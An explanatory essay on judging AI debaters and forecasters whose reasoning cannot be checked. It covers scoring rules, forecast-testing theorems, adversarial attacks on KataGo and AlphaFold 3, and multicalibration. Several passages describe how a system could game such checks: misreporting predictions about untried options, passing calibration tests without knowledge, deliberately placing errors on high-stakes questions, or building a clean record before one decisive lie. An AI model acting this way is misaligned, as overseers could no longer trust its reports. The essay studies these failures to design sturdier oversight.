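A judge can score a prediction against what happened without following the reasoning behind it. This is outcome-deferred scoring, and forecasting contests already use it. It works well for questions that resolve within months. But if a question takes ten years to resolve, the result will arrive long after people have replaced the system that made the prediction. Other questions never resolve, such as whether a past policy caused a recession.

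One proposed remedy is to tie a question about the distant future to one that can be checked sooner. In Lehmann's example of this method, called choice-matching, forecasters predict what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a certain fusion milestone by 2030. Each forecaster's reward depends partly on how accurately they predict the milestone and partly on how accurately it is predicted by people who gave similar answers about 2100. Someone who doubts fusion should therefore give a low share for 2100, because they expect other doubters to predict the milestone most accurately.

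This depends on forecasters seeing a close connection between the two questions. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their willingness to pay for planting trees. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought people who would pay more for one would pay less for the other. A long-term forecast that rests on intuition might have no suitable nearby question.

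Scoring also fails when the predicted outcome would prevent the forecaster from being paid. In Lehmann's example, a forecaster will be paid only if a firm survives, so they do best to report that the risk of bankruptcy is zero. The same would apply to an AI system that predicts whether a plan will cause a catastrophe, if nobody would be left to score its answer.

### Predictions that affect what happens

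A public prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail. Proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain. With the logarithmic rule, the best possible expected score is −0.69 for an event with a 50% chance and −0.06 for one with a 99% chance. A system that can influence events with its predictions therefore has an incentive to make those events more predictable, even if that helps no one.

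*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a predictor that chooses each output only to be the best possible prediction, and never to make later predictions easier. Even so, a single prediction can make itself come true, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it. Hubinger therefore proposes that the predictor say what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. People could train it to do this by keeping some predictions secret and scoring only those. This works for the bank, but the predictor is then scored only on cases where nobody acted on its warning.

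### Options nobody chose

Predictions about several options raise a further problem, because people usually see the outcome of only the one they choose. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance, and the judge will choose whichever plan Alice rates higher. If she is honest, the judge chooses A, and her expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If she says that A has no chance and B has a 5% chance, the judge chooses B. Her expected score is then higher, at −0.20, and her lie about A goes undetected because A is never tried.

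*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) notes that markets designed to guide decisions deal with this by giving every option some chance of being chosen. If the judge carries out the plan that looks worse 1% of the time and multiplies Alice's score by 100 when that happens, she can't gain by misreporting her prediction for either plan. But the judge must then occasionally carry out a plan that everyone expects to fail, which may be acceptable for a cheap experiment but hardly for a plan that might be dangerous.

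Even honest predictions can mislead if the choice of action isn't random. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market that predicts death rates with and without a health programme. The market may predict more deaths with the programme even if the programme saves lives, because politicians will adopt the programme only if many people are already dying.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

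If no outcome will ever be available, the judge can compare forecasters with each other. In Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns a score based on the final forecast, *r*. A forecaster who changes the market's probability from *p* to *q* earns

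*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose Alice raises the probability that a government will fall from 50% to 70%. She earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. She doesn't have to give a reason, so the market can reward an intuition.

The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the last forecaster knows everything the earlier forecasts revealed, plus what several people added after them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. Forecasters who collude by all repeating the same number earn nothing. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and each have information that is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. The paper doesn't include an experiment.

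Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy with AI systems. If every system has learned to recognise huskies by the snow, each new forecast will confirm the mistake, and a system that used the ears instead would lose points. Using copies of one model would make this worse.

The self-resolving market is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people's answers using other people's answers. The simplest version rewards two people for giving the same answer, which discourages expertise. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

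More sophisticated versions in effect take into account how much someone's answer should change our expectations of other people's answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but often not the most profitable one. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Players who received a fixed payment were more truthful.

In a study with 1,284 participants, one group earned rewards for predicting the forecasts of people with excellent records. This group was more accurate than participants with no such incentive, and not significantly less accurate than those whose rewards depended on the real outcomes. But the participants may have assumed that these forecasters were close to the truth. A judge who needs help from the most capable AI systems may have no better forecaster to compare those systems with.

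Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them. Much of the most encouraging evidence comes from experiments that told people honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. Telling people this seems to make them more truthful, but it probably wouldn't work on an AI debater in training, which learns from the scores it actually receives.

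## Whether a debater who knows nothing can pass the test

A good score doesn't always show that a debater knows something. This is a problem for a judge who accepts a debater's claims because of the debater's track record, or who scores predictions instead of hearing arguments. Economists who study how to test forecasters have proved that someone who knows nothing about the future can pass almost any test of a certain kind. They have also found some ways to prevent this.

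### What a Brier score measures

A forecaster who says 50% every day can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. The Brier score, or average squared error, takes this into account because it combines three quantities:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

Suppose the days are grouped by the probability the forecaster stated. The calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and its share of wet days, averaged over all the days. Discrimination is the squared difference between each group's share of wet days and the overall share, averaged the same way. If the overall share is *b*, base-rate uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the weather.

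In the table, it rains on five days out of ten, so base-rate uncertainty is 0.25.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% on five days (four wet), 20% on the others (one wet) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 90% and 10% on those same days | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 90% on every wet day, 10% on every dry day | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

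The last forecaster is clearly the best of the four, but a judge who looked only at calibration would rank the first above her. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) uses a similar pair of forecasters to suggest that calibration is a weak criterion. Bad calibration is still informative. The paper also quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened only 15% of the time.

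The Brier score is hard to interpret alone, because a good value depends on how predictable the weather is. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who always says 2% scores about 0.02 with no skill. The judge can't tell whether 0.02 is impressive without knowing the best possible score there. Foster and Vohra raise this problem for the logarithmic score. They conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters, but not for testing whether one forecaster is right about an unknown process.

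### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

The forecaster who always says 50% has to know how often it rains. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a simple test that someone can pass without knowing even that. The judge compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever her average is below the share of rainy days so far and 0% whenever it is above. In effect, she predicts that each day will be like the one before. After 100 days, her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather was.

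A calibration test is stricter because it checks each stated probability separately. If wet and dry days alternate, it never rains when she says 100%, so she fails. But Foster and Vohra had proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who can randomise her forecasts can, given enough days, get her calibration error as close to zero as she likes on any sequence of outcomes, as long as she learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast.

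This works even if an opponent who has seen all her past forecasts chooses the weather to make her fail. She has to randomise because the opponent could otherwise work out her next forecast, then make it rain if the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry if it was 50% or higher. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker":

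1. Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself be random. She can then work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest value on a list such as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on.
2. Over enough days, the share of wet days will be close to each value she announces. So she has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.
3. The game is finite and both players can randomise, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It follows that the forecaster has a single strategy that does equally well against every rainmaker.
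4. She can use this strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

The third step looks like a mistake. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Hart reports that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

Hart also proves that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error, which is the average unsquared distance between the forecasts and the frequencies, down to 1/*N*. Reducing the expected error to 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 forecasts, which an AI system could make very quickly if the outcomes were available. Reducing it to 1 point takes at most a million.

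The judge could also check calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days and two dry days, and the forecaster says 50% every day. She is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, but a judge who checked the days that follow two dry ones would catch her, because it always rains then. However, Foster and Vohra describe a later theorem showing that a forecaster who randomises can, in the long run, pass every such check that a computer program could carry out. They add that calibration guarantees only that past forecasts fit past outcomes, so future forecasts may not fit what happens.

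### Why other tests of a single forecaster fail

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result far beyond calibration. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The judge passes or fails the forecaster after a fixed number of outcomes, using only her forecasts and what happened.
- An expert who states the true probabilities passes with a high probability, say 95%, whatever the true probabilities are.
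- The forecaster knows the test and can randomise.

She therefore has a way of forecasting that passes at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence, even if she knows nothing about it. The proof uses Hart's kind of game, except that the forecaster now wins by passing the test. If she knew how the outcomes were produced, she could state the true probabilities and pass, by the second assumption. The minimax theorem then gives her one strategy that works however the outcomes are produced.

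A one-day test shows the difficulty. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains. The judge can't fail her, because an expert who correctly said 30% would see rain 30% of the time. If experts must pass 95% of the time, the judge can safely fail only people who gave less than a 5% chance to what happened, so anyone who says 50% will pass.

Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit, so the judge can collect data forever and fail the forecaster at any point. The judge can use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts the forecaster actually made. If a true expert fails at most 5% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can keep her own chance of failing just above 5%, by as small a margin as she likes. Shmaya proved a similar result for a wider class of tests, which includes practically any test of this kind that someone could define.

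Heavier penalties don't help either. Suppose the judge pays a forecaster $10 and fines her $200 if she fails the test. A true expert who fails 5% of the time breaks even on average. Olszewski and Sandroni's result implies that if the payment is even slightly above $10, an ignorant forecaster can also expect a profit on every possible sequence.

### Which assumptions a judge could drop

Keeping the test secret helps somewhat. The forecaster can still pass if she knows how likely the judge is to pick each test. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy gives her a positive chance of passing every test of this kind.

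The judge could also ask for forecasts about events that never happened. A complete theory of the weather includes claims such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after", and the judge can use such claims even if tomorrow is dry. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test of complete theories that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. A human expert could hardly write out a complete theory, but a judge could in principle run a saved copy of an AI debater on any number of invented histories. The known tests of this type aren't practical, though, and some could take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

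Another option is to let some true experts fail. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers only theories that people can learn from data. The expert must name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. An expert who knows the true process passes, and an uninformed one can't manipulate the test. The economist Colin Stewart shows that a judge with prior beliefs about the process can usually test experts effectively if true experts may fail in cases the judge considers unlikely.

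A judge in a debate could probably require a debater to do clearly better than the base rate. This would fail an expert who correctly says that every claim has a 50% chance of being true, but she couldn't help settle a dispute anyway. If the debater must also seal all her answers before learning any outcomes, as in the procedure for track records, she can't adjust her forecasts as she goes. A debater with no relevant information could then pass only by luck. This is an inference from the theorems' assumptions. Passing would also show only that the debater knows something about the class of questions, which might be one crude pattern, such as that governments with small majorities tend to fall.

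### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose a fair coin flip sets each day's chance of rain at either 80% or 20%. Alice can see the coin, but Bob can't. If Bob were alone, he could say 50% every day, and that would be the true probability as far as anyone who couldn't see the coin could tell. A judge who must pass true experts would have to pass him. Once Alice joins him, the judge can see that someone knows more than Bob.

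*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses this difference to reverse the impossibility result. Its test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and picks the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose the outcome Alice considers more likely happens on eight days out of ten. Her product is then about 6.9 times Bob's (1.6⁸ × 0.4²). If the pattern continues for another ten days, it is about 47 times as large.

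The test guarantees that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, an uninformed rival is unlikely to win unless his forecasts were close to those probabilities on all but a limited number of days. That number depends on how sure the judge wants to be, but not on the rival's strategy. The judge needs no prior knowledge of the process being forecast.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead extends the calibration test. Suppose one expert often gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise when another gives 30%. The judge can check how often unemployment rose in the months with that pair of forecasts. That rate can't be both 40% and 30%, so at least one expert must fail if they keep disagreeing this way.

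Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert always passes in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, a false one is certain to fail for all but a small set of true processes. ("Small" is a technical term from topology here, and doesn't mean that such processes are unlikely.) The false expert fails in finite time, but there may be no single time limit that covers every case.

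The forecasters have to answer at the same time, because *Calibeating* (2022) shows that someone who sees another person's forecast first can do at least as well without knowing anything about the subject. In the table of ten days, the third forecaster said 90% and 10% when the frequencies were 80% and 20%. A copycat who learned to replace her 90% with 80% and her 10% with 20% would score 0.16, which is better than her 0.17. The copycat would look like the better expert but couldn't make these forecasts without seeing hers.

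The guarantees also depend on at least one forecaster knowing the truth. Foster and Vohra report a result from Sandroni and Olszewski's *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (2009) that if no forecaster knows the truth, each can make up forecasts that pass the comparison, without coordinating and however the data turn out. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that two false experts can't both pass, except on a small set of outcome sequences, but some true experts fail it too. This test also works only if the false experts randomise independently. If they can correlate their forecasts, they can act as one person and both pass.

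### How much computing an ignorant forecaster needs

The minimax theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but finding and following it could take an enormous amount of computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard problems.

One version of the test uses factoring, the problem that made RSA-2048 useful for obfuscated arguments. The outcomes are zeros and ones that may encode a large number followed by its prime factors. The judge fails the forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave them less than, say, a 5% chance. True experts rarely fail, because events that they correctly give less than a 5% chance rarely happen.

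An ignorant forecaster who wants to pass on every sequence must give the right factors at least a 5% chance, whatever the number is. Anyone could then factor a number by sampling guesses from her forecasts, which would take about 20 attempts on average. So if factoring is too hard for her, she will fail on some sequences.

In the 2006 version of the paper, Fortnow and Vohra also describe a test that a forecaster who knows nothing could pass only if she could solve any problem in PSPACE. They suggest that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms.

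That seems too reassuring for a judge who relies on ordinary tests. *Expressible inspections* (2013) points out that for every calibration test, researchers have found an efficient way for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Fortnow and Vohra's guarantee covers specially designed tests, and only ensures that an efficient ignorant forecaster will fail on some possible process. Questions about whether governments will fall don't contain large numbers and their factors, so a judge couldn't use such a test to catch a bluffer.

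Foster and Vohra draw a more useful lesson, which is to be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than itself. A judge who checks a large AI model's forecasts with a few lines of arithmetic is in this position.

### Scoring two debaters on the same questions

None of these theorems is about AI debate, so applying them takes some inference. A judge who scores both debaters on the same questions is closer to the favourable case than one who tests a single debater. If Alice has a real intuition about governments and Bob doesn't, her forecasts should eventually score better than his, and she doesn't have to explain them. The judge should collect both sets of forecasts before either debater sees the other's.

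The usual debate setup makes this harder because both debaters are often copies of one model. If they give the same forecasts, neither outperforms the other, and Feinberg and Stewart's test becomes an ordinary calibration test, which a debater who knows nothing can pass. Comparing forecasts is informative only if the debaters know different things, but prover-estimator debate needs each debater to know what the other knows. A judge might therefore want to compare the debaters' forecasts with those of a model that someone else trained on different data.

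Alice and Bob have less reason to collude in a debate because their interests are opposed, but if they are copies of each other, their forecasts can be correlated without collusion. For example, two copies that start from the same random seed will make the same "random" choices. The judge should at least give them independent sources of randomness.

If both debaters are uninformed, one of them can still win by a large margin. Suppose Alice forecasts a 90% chance of rain every day for ten days, Bob forecasts 70%, and it stays dry. The product of the probabilities Bob gave to dry weather is about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times Alice's, although both forecast terribly. Someone who said 50% every day would have beaten Bob by about 165 to 1. The judge therefore still needs to compare both debaters with a simple rule, and should give no weight to either debater's intuition unless it clearly beats that rule.

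## Whether a good record holds when an opponent chooses the question

A debater who clearly beats every simple rule on a random sample of questions has shown her average accuracy. But in a debate, Alice decides how to split her claim into subclaims and Bob decides which subclaim to dispute, so the disputed question isn't drawn at random. Suppose Alice's intuition is wrong once in 1,000 cases. Then it will be wrong on about ten of the 10,000 questions Bob could raise, and he needs to find only one of those ten.

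The table shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of questions Bob can choose from, if the errors are independent.

| Questions Bob can choose from | Chance that Alice is wrong on at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

If Bob can't tell which questions Alice gets wrong, he can do no better than pick at random, and her record is still a fair guide. So the danger depends on how easily an opponent can find the errors. Alice can exploit errors too. If the judge trusts a heuristic because of its record, she can build an argument for a false answer around a question on which the heuristic is wrong in her favour.

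### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that an opponent can find such errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position, much as Bob can question copies of Alice. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

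The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo ran at a setting well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move. The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses one move before the capture.

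A judge who knew how good KataGo's evaluations are in ordinary games would have had no reason to doubt that 99%. Go players had been using the program since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

People can reproduce the wins. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

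Debate could help here, because once someone has found the ring, it is easy to explain why the stones are in danger. An honest Bob could use that explanation to expose a false evaluation. But the judge has a problem when Bob or Alice picks a question with no such explanation, because the record is then the only evidence.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network, even when KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new attacker against each defended program.

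| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Much more training on positions from known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The retrained programs defended well against attacks they had already faced. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, but the attacker in the table beat it far more often, using only 26% as much computing power. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring, which a human player would find no harder to counter than the original.

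The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the nine-round program's computing power, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Even so, the program's record against old opponents was weak evidence of how it would do against a new one.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a different type of network had it too. A program that learns only from games against itself may never meet the positions that would correct its mistake. Debaters that train against copies of themselves could develop blind spots in the same way.

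It is unclear how far these results carry over. A Go attacker can steer a whole game towards the position it wants, while Bob may get to choose only one question. On the other hand, Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be unusually favourable for defence, because the programs are so strong and an attacker can only place stones or pass. Someone choosing questions in ordinary language has many more options.

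### Proteins with the familiar parts removed

The Go attacker needed a lot of training to find KataGo's errors. Researchers have found errors in protein-structure predictors simply by changing an input until the familiar answer no longer made sense.

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs can predict where a small molecule will bind to a protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of them on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They swapped the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP for glycine, the smallest amino acid, and all four programs still put the ATP in the same place. They then used bulky amino acids, which filled the pocket where the ATP binds. In physical simulations the ATP never stayed in the filled pocket, but two programs still put it entirely inside, and the other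 two kept it close to its old position.

Masters and colleagues repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. When its confidence score was above 80 out of 100, it put the ligand in the position known from experiments 78% of the time for the natural protein. After they disrupted the binding site, it still put the ligand there between 42% and 52% of the time, depending on the change. Some of those predictions may be right, because in the simulations of the ATP example the ligand still bound 42% of the time after the switch to glycine, compared with 61% before.

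In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made larger changes to 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should disrupt the structure most. Even with 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Its mean confidence was 0.73 with 5% changed and 0.62 with 20%, still above the usual high-confidence threshold of 0.6. It dropped into the low range only at 40%.

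Nobody has determined the real structures of these altered proteins, though Feldman and colleagues think it highly unlikely that so many would keep their shape. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) does compare predictions with measured changes for mutations of single amino acids. AlphaFold 3 and a similar program, Boltz-2, had limited accuracy, particularly for the most disruptive mutations.

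A dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose Alice wants the judge to believe that a drug will still work on a mutated virus. She could cite a confident prediction that the drug stays in its usual pocket, along with the program's excellent record. The record would be real, but nearly all of it would come from proteins found in nature.

The confidence scores give some warning. In *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, Vogt, Roßberg and colleagues (2026) took nanobodies (small antibodies) and replaced the parts that normally attach to a target with a single repeated amino acid. Scores for individual parts of the structure were best at flagging the altered sequences. But many scores that did well at this did poorly at identifying which nanobodies really bind a target, and no single score was best at both. The judge would therefore need to know which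 score to use for each question.

### Failures that a system could place

KataGo's and AlphaFold 3's failures were not deliberate, but UK AISI worries that a more capable system could choose which questions it gets wrong. If researchers can solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, learning theory will usually guarantee that a trained system is right in a share 1 − *ε* of cases, where *ε* is small. The theory treats the remaining failures as randomly scattered across the questions, but in the worst case the system controls where they occur.

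Suppose a company asks a system 100,000 questions a year, and a wrong answer to any of ten of them would be disastrous. If *ε* is 0.001, the guarantee allows 100 wrong answers. If the errors are random, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of the ten is among them. A system that could recognise the ten could get all of them wrong and still be right 99.99% of the time.

As one remedy, UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single answer decides anything important. If each answer has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority of three will be wrong only about three times in a million. But this doesn't help if the system gives the same wrong answer whenever it recognises an important question. When a request has many acceptable answers, as a request for a computer program does, UK AISI also wants a way to randomise among them, so that the system can't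 pick the one that serves some other purpose. Nobody has yet worked out how to guarantee the right kind of randomness.

A reply in the comments under UK AISI's research agenda proposes a stricter test for errors by human judges. It assumes that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The debate protocol then checks whether someone could place those errors to reverse the conclusion and, if so, reports the answer as uncertain. A judge could treat a learned heuristic the same way. This would have a serious drawback, because an argument with thirty steps that must all hold would fail whenever the assumed share of errors allowed even one mistake among them.

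A system could also build trust by answering easy questions correctly, then lie on one that matters, like a chess adviser who gives good advice until the decisive move. Its heuristic may be perfect, since the system finds the right answer and reports a different one. After 3,000 correct answers, a single lie lowers its accuracy only to 99.97%, which is still better than the one in 1,000 error rate the judge was prepared to accept. Marking the lie as an error afterwards won't deter the system if it gains more by lying than it loses from a damaged record.

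To guard against this, the judge could plant test questions that look as important as the real ones, but such questions are hardest to write for the decisions where people most need help. The judge could also refuse to let a record on low-stakes questions support a high-stakes decision, but then most records would be too weak to use when the stakes are high.

### Letting chance choose

The simplest solution is for the judge, rather than the debaters, to choose the disputed question by drawing it at random from the questions that the record covers. Alice's error rate of one in 1,000 then applies again. This works for a company that wants to know how well a system handles thousands of similar tasks, but not for someone deciding whether to approve a particular plan, because the answer to a random question about other plans doesn't help them.

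The judge could keep the main question and choose only the subclaims at random, but debate would then lose much of its power. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to pick the right half about thirty times in a row. If coin tosses made those choices and only one number was wrong, the chance of reaching it would be about one in a billion. Random choice works better when a false conclusion needs many false subclaims. If a quarter of the subclaims are false, eleven random draws have a better than 95% chance of including at least one false subclaim.

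As a compromise between letting Bob choose freely and choosing at random, the judge could draw ten questions at random and let Bob pick one. This limits the chance of an error to about 1%, according to the table at the start. More generally, if Bob's choice makes no question more than *K* times as likely to come up as it was in the record, the chance of an error is at most *K* times the record's error rate. But the restriction also applies to an honest Bob, who can't show the judge a lie he has found if it isn't among the ten questions.

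### Noticing when a question is unlike the record

The judge could let the debaters choose freely but give the record less weight when a question looks unfamiliar. The judge has good reason to do this with structure predictors. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four programs on 2,600 protein–ligand structures published after the programs' training data ended. The less a structure resembled the training data, the less accurate the predictions were. The researchers describe this problem as independent of the programs' confidence scores, so a judge can't count on those scores to reveal it.

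Resemblance to the training data is also an imperfect guide. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) compared several warning signs across seven programs, measuring how often each ranked a correct prediction above an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. A standard confidence score reached 76%, and resemblance to the training data 77%. Agreement among 25 repeated predictions for the same input did best, at 87%.

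Agreement also predicted accuracy better than resemblance did when the two conflicted. Predictions were right in 169 of 205 cases when they agreed closely on an unfamiliar structure, but in only 65 of 212 when they were scattered and the structure was familiar. Measuring resemblance also requires knowing the true structure, so nobody could use it in advance, whereas anyone can measure agreement by running the program 25 times.

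All of this evidence comes from natural proteins that nobody had chosen to fool the programs. Broster and colleagues point out that a program can return the same wrong answer every time. An opponent could look for questions where this happens, or alter a question so that it still looks familiar. Masters and colleagues suggest that their altered binding sites still looked familiar to the programs. Most of the programs rely on a search for related proteins, and the search probably found the same relatives as it did before the changes.

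A judge who discounted every answer about unfamiliar cases would also throw away real knowledge. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three programs on an enzyme with ligands unlike those in their training data. The programs put 90% to 92% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 80% for a conventional method. This is only one enzyme, and finding the right area is easier than finding the exact position. But Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, also concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics in addition to memorising examples.

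### Records that hold within subgroups

Alice's record would be harder to exploit if it held within many groups of questions, and not just on average. Suppose she gives each of 1,000 governments a 90% chance of survival, and 900 of them survive. She is perfectly calibrated on average, but 760 of the 800 established governments survived (95%), compared with only 140 of the 200 new ones (70%). Bob can pick a question about a new government, knowing that her 90% is too high.

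Multicalibration rules this out. The judge fixes a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap, and a tolerance *α*. Alice's forecasts are multicalibrated if, for every subgroup *S* in the collection and every probability *v* that she states,

| average outcome among the cases in *S* that she gave probability *v*, minus *v* | ≤ *α*.

In practice, the judge ignores combinations with too few cases to measure.

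The judge can repair forecasts that fail this test without understanding how Alice makes them. A program finds a subgroup and a stated probability where the gap exceeds *α*, replaces the probability with the observed frequency, and repeats. In the example, it would change 90% to 95% for established governments and to 70% for new ones, which improves the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.080. Each correction that affects a share *γ* of the cases lowers the score by more than *γα*². The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end. If the program corrects only groups with at least 1% of the cases and gaps above 5 points, it needs fewer than 40,000 corrections.

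The main difficulty is getting enough data. A judge who needs 738 cases to measure one accuracy to within 5 points needs only about 3,500 in each subgroup to be equally sure about a million subgroups at once. But if a subgroup contains 1% of all questions, the judge needs about 350,000 scored questions to fill it, and if it contains one question in 10,000, about 35 million. Collecting that many may be feasible for proteins, but not for governments, because too few have ever existed.

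Multicalibration also describes averages, but over smaller groups. If Bob can pick a single case, he may find one of the few errors in a subgroup with an excellent record. The judge could instead let him name the subgroup and then draw a case from it at random, so that the guarantee would apply to the case drawn.

But the guarantee covers only the subgroups in the judge's collection. Someone checking KataGo's record in 2021 might have looked separately at openings, endgames and close games, but probably wouldn't have thought to check games with a large ring of stones.

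## What chess shows about debating judgments that cannot be explained

Few experiments have given a person advisers who all understand a question much better than the person does, but not all of whom want to help. Volunteers have tried this with chess, where anyone can find out afterwards which adviser was right. Other researchers have tried to extract a chess engine's reasons, put them into words or teach them to people.

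### Why chess makes a good test

Engines have been far stronger than people for decades, so a human judge really does need their help. Their evaluations also convert into probabilities. An engine gives its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, use a formula from Lichess to turn an advantage of *c* centipawns into a winning chance:

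1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368*c*)).

An advantage of one pawn comes to 59%, and two pawns to 68%. (The formula describes games between people, who often let an advantage slip. Between strong engines, three pawns nearly always win.)

When few pieces are left, nobody has to rely on an estimate, because computers have worked backwards from the final positions to build tables that give the result of every such ending with perfect play. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) mentions tables for up to six pieces, and larger ones cover seven. The tables give exact answers without explaining them, and the best moves can look weird even to good players.

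A chess engine usually scores a position by combining a neural network's instant evaluation with a search, which produces a line of play that a debater can quote. The instant evaluation alone is the closest thing in chess to a claim made without an argument.

### One line out of 24 million

Even a quoted line is only a small part of an argument. If each player has 30 legal moves at every turn, ten half-moves (five by each player) allow 30^10 lines of play, or about 590 trillion. To prove that White can reach a winning position, Alice needs only one good move for White at each turn, but she has to cover every reply by Black. With ideal pruning, that still leaves 30^5 lines, or about 24 million, and the line of best play that an engine prints is one of them.

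Bob could narrow this down by choosing Black's replies himself while Alice answers with White's moves, so the judge would have to follow only one line. But Alice and Bob would then be playing the game out, and few other disputes, such as those over a diagnosis or a ten-year forecast, can be settled that way. Researchers will learn little about such questions from a chess experiment that gives the debaters enough time and lets them quote lines of any length.

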